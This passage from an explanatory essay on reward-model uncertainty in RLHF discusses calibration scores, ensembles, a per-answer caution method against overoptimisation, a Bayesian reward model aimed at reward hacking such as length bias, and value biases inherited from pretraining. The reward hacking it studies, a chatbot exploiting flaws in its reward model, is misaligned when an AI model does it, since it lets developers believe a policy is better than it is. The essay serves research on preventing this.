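- one language model fine-tuned with DPO and run 20 times with different parts of its final representation switched off at random
- a last layer with a Laplace approximation

Each method gives every answer a score and an interval around it. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The paper also measures calibration. If a model is well calibrated, answers with a predicted 80% chance of winning do so 80% of the time. A separate measure checks whether the true frequencies stay within the model's upper and lower limits,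 though very wide limits pass this check easily.

To rank the methods, the paper combines accuracy and confidence in one score:

(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

Suppose a model gets 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 10 wrong, two of them confidently. Its score is 40/102 − 2/30, or 0.33. If it made the same predictions but always reported zero uncertainty, it would score 100/102 − 10/30, or 0.65. A confident mistake lowers the score by only 3.4 times as much as a confident correct answer raises it, so an accurate model scores higher by being confident about everything. The paper acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and it rejects badly calibrated settings before ranking the rest. Even so, a high rank is weak evidence that a method reports high uncertainty when it is wrong.

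The paper tested language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using three training datasets and one benchmark, RewardBench. The Laplace last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns because they tended to be overconfident.

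The result for frozen models makes sense because a last layer can only combine features that the network already has. The uncertainty estimate therefore leaves out any doubt about those features, as it did with the 64 frozen features in the Atari experiments. *RewardUQ* deliberately does not train chatbots against its reward models. Its calibration results are for benchmark answers, and overoptimisation produces kinds of answers that the benchmark may not include.

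### Whether the estimates prevent overoptimisation

Ono and colleagues ran that further test. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, an ensemble of three reward models with the variance penalty, and a method of their own. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge, a stronger model, scored above a human-written answer.

| Task and chatbot | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble with variance penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
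|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summarisation tests. On the two instruction-following tests, it prevented most or all of the damage from overoptimisation, but the chatbot ended up only about as good as it was at the start. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ensembles, because Ono and colleagues used smaller members to keep the total size equal. However, larger members didn't help in the one setting where they tried them, summaries with Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run.

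Their own method also uses uncertainty, but about a narrower question. During training, an answer becomes more likely if its score is above the average for its prompt and less likely if it is below. They therefore ask how far the last layer's weights would have to move to put the answer on the other side of the average. If A is the answer's score minus the average, and h − h̄ is the difference between its representation and the average representation, that distance is

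Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the amount of caution. An answer keeps nearly its full effect when Δ is much larger than ε, but pushes the chatbot in the opposite direction when Δ is below ε. Prompt-specific constants cancel because both A and h − h̄ are differences. The method needs only one reward model and doesn't need that model's training data.

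The method from Ono and colleagues gave the best result in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, at 78.3%. The researchers tuned each method using verdicts from the same judge that scored the results, so all the figures are probably a little high. Being cautious about the reward model also didn't remove the need for a penalty on moving away from the reference policy. When they cut that penalty to a tenth of its usual value, the gold score collapsed with their method too.

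*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports gains from a reward model whose last layer is a distribution over weights. The reward is a sum of non-negative factors, and the prior pushes most of them towards zero. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the Bayesian model was 74.2% accurate on held-out data, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

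The evidence from training chatbots is weaker. The paper reports that one chatbot's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 62.83% to 74.98% after training. But the eight scores it lists for the original chatbot average 67.5%, and more than half of the remaining gain comes from one trivia test. For a second chatbot, the listed scores average 62.1% before training and 62.3% after. In a small blind test, two experts preferred the first chatbot's answers after training 51% of the time and its original answers 31% of the time. The design both uses fewer factors and represents uncertainty, so the gains may come only from using fewer factors.

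### How much of the consistent set an ensemble covers

An ensemble is a poor sample of the reward functions that fit the comparisons. Suppose ten designers fit the coffee robot's t by maximum likelihood, each starting from a different random value. The likelihood has a single peak, so all ten get t = 0.43. Their ensemble has no spread, although every value from 0.4 to 0.5 agrees with both answers. The spread of an ensemble shows how much the result of training varies, which can be much less than the variation among reward functions that fit the comparisons.

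Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, so the result varies with the random seed. Developers can increase this variation by training each ensemble member on a different sample of the data. The 20 small networks in *RewardUQ* start from different random weights, and the training objective can include a penalty for moving far from those starting weights. But all the ensemble members share a language model, which accounts for most of what they have in common.

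Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on the same comparisons can score answers quite differently if they start from different language models. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, and the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the top ten words for those built on Gemma included an average of five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. Those built on Llama averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom.

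The language models' word probabilities already showed the same difference before any training on preferences. The difference was also surprisingly persistent when Christian and colleagues trained new reward models with identical data and settings. The comparisons provided little information about the relative value of love and freedom, so the starting model determined it, much as a prior would. Reward models in an ensemble built entirely on Llama could therefore give freedom very similar scores, and the developer might mistake that agreement for evidence of what people value.

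Disagreement within an ensemble is more informative than agreement. If two members fit the comparisons about equally well but rank two new answers differently, the comparisons probably don't settle which answer is better. Even if all the members agree, a reward model built on another language model might fit the comparisons just as well and disagree with them. Agreement is more informative when the ensemble uses several language models, or at least several pretraining runs, as Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest.

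Covering every reward function that fits the comparisons wouldn't solve the problem either. A network with billions of parameters can fit every comparison and still give almost any score to an unfamiliar answer, so a worst-case rule over all such networks would reject nearly everything that people hadn't already compared. The coffee robot's shared weights prevent this. Developers of language models need a similar restriction on which reward functions to consider, and the choice of starting model currently provides much of it.
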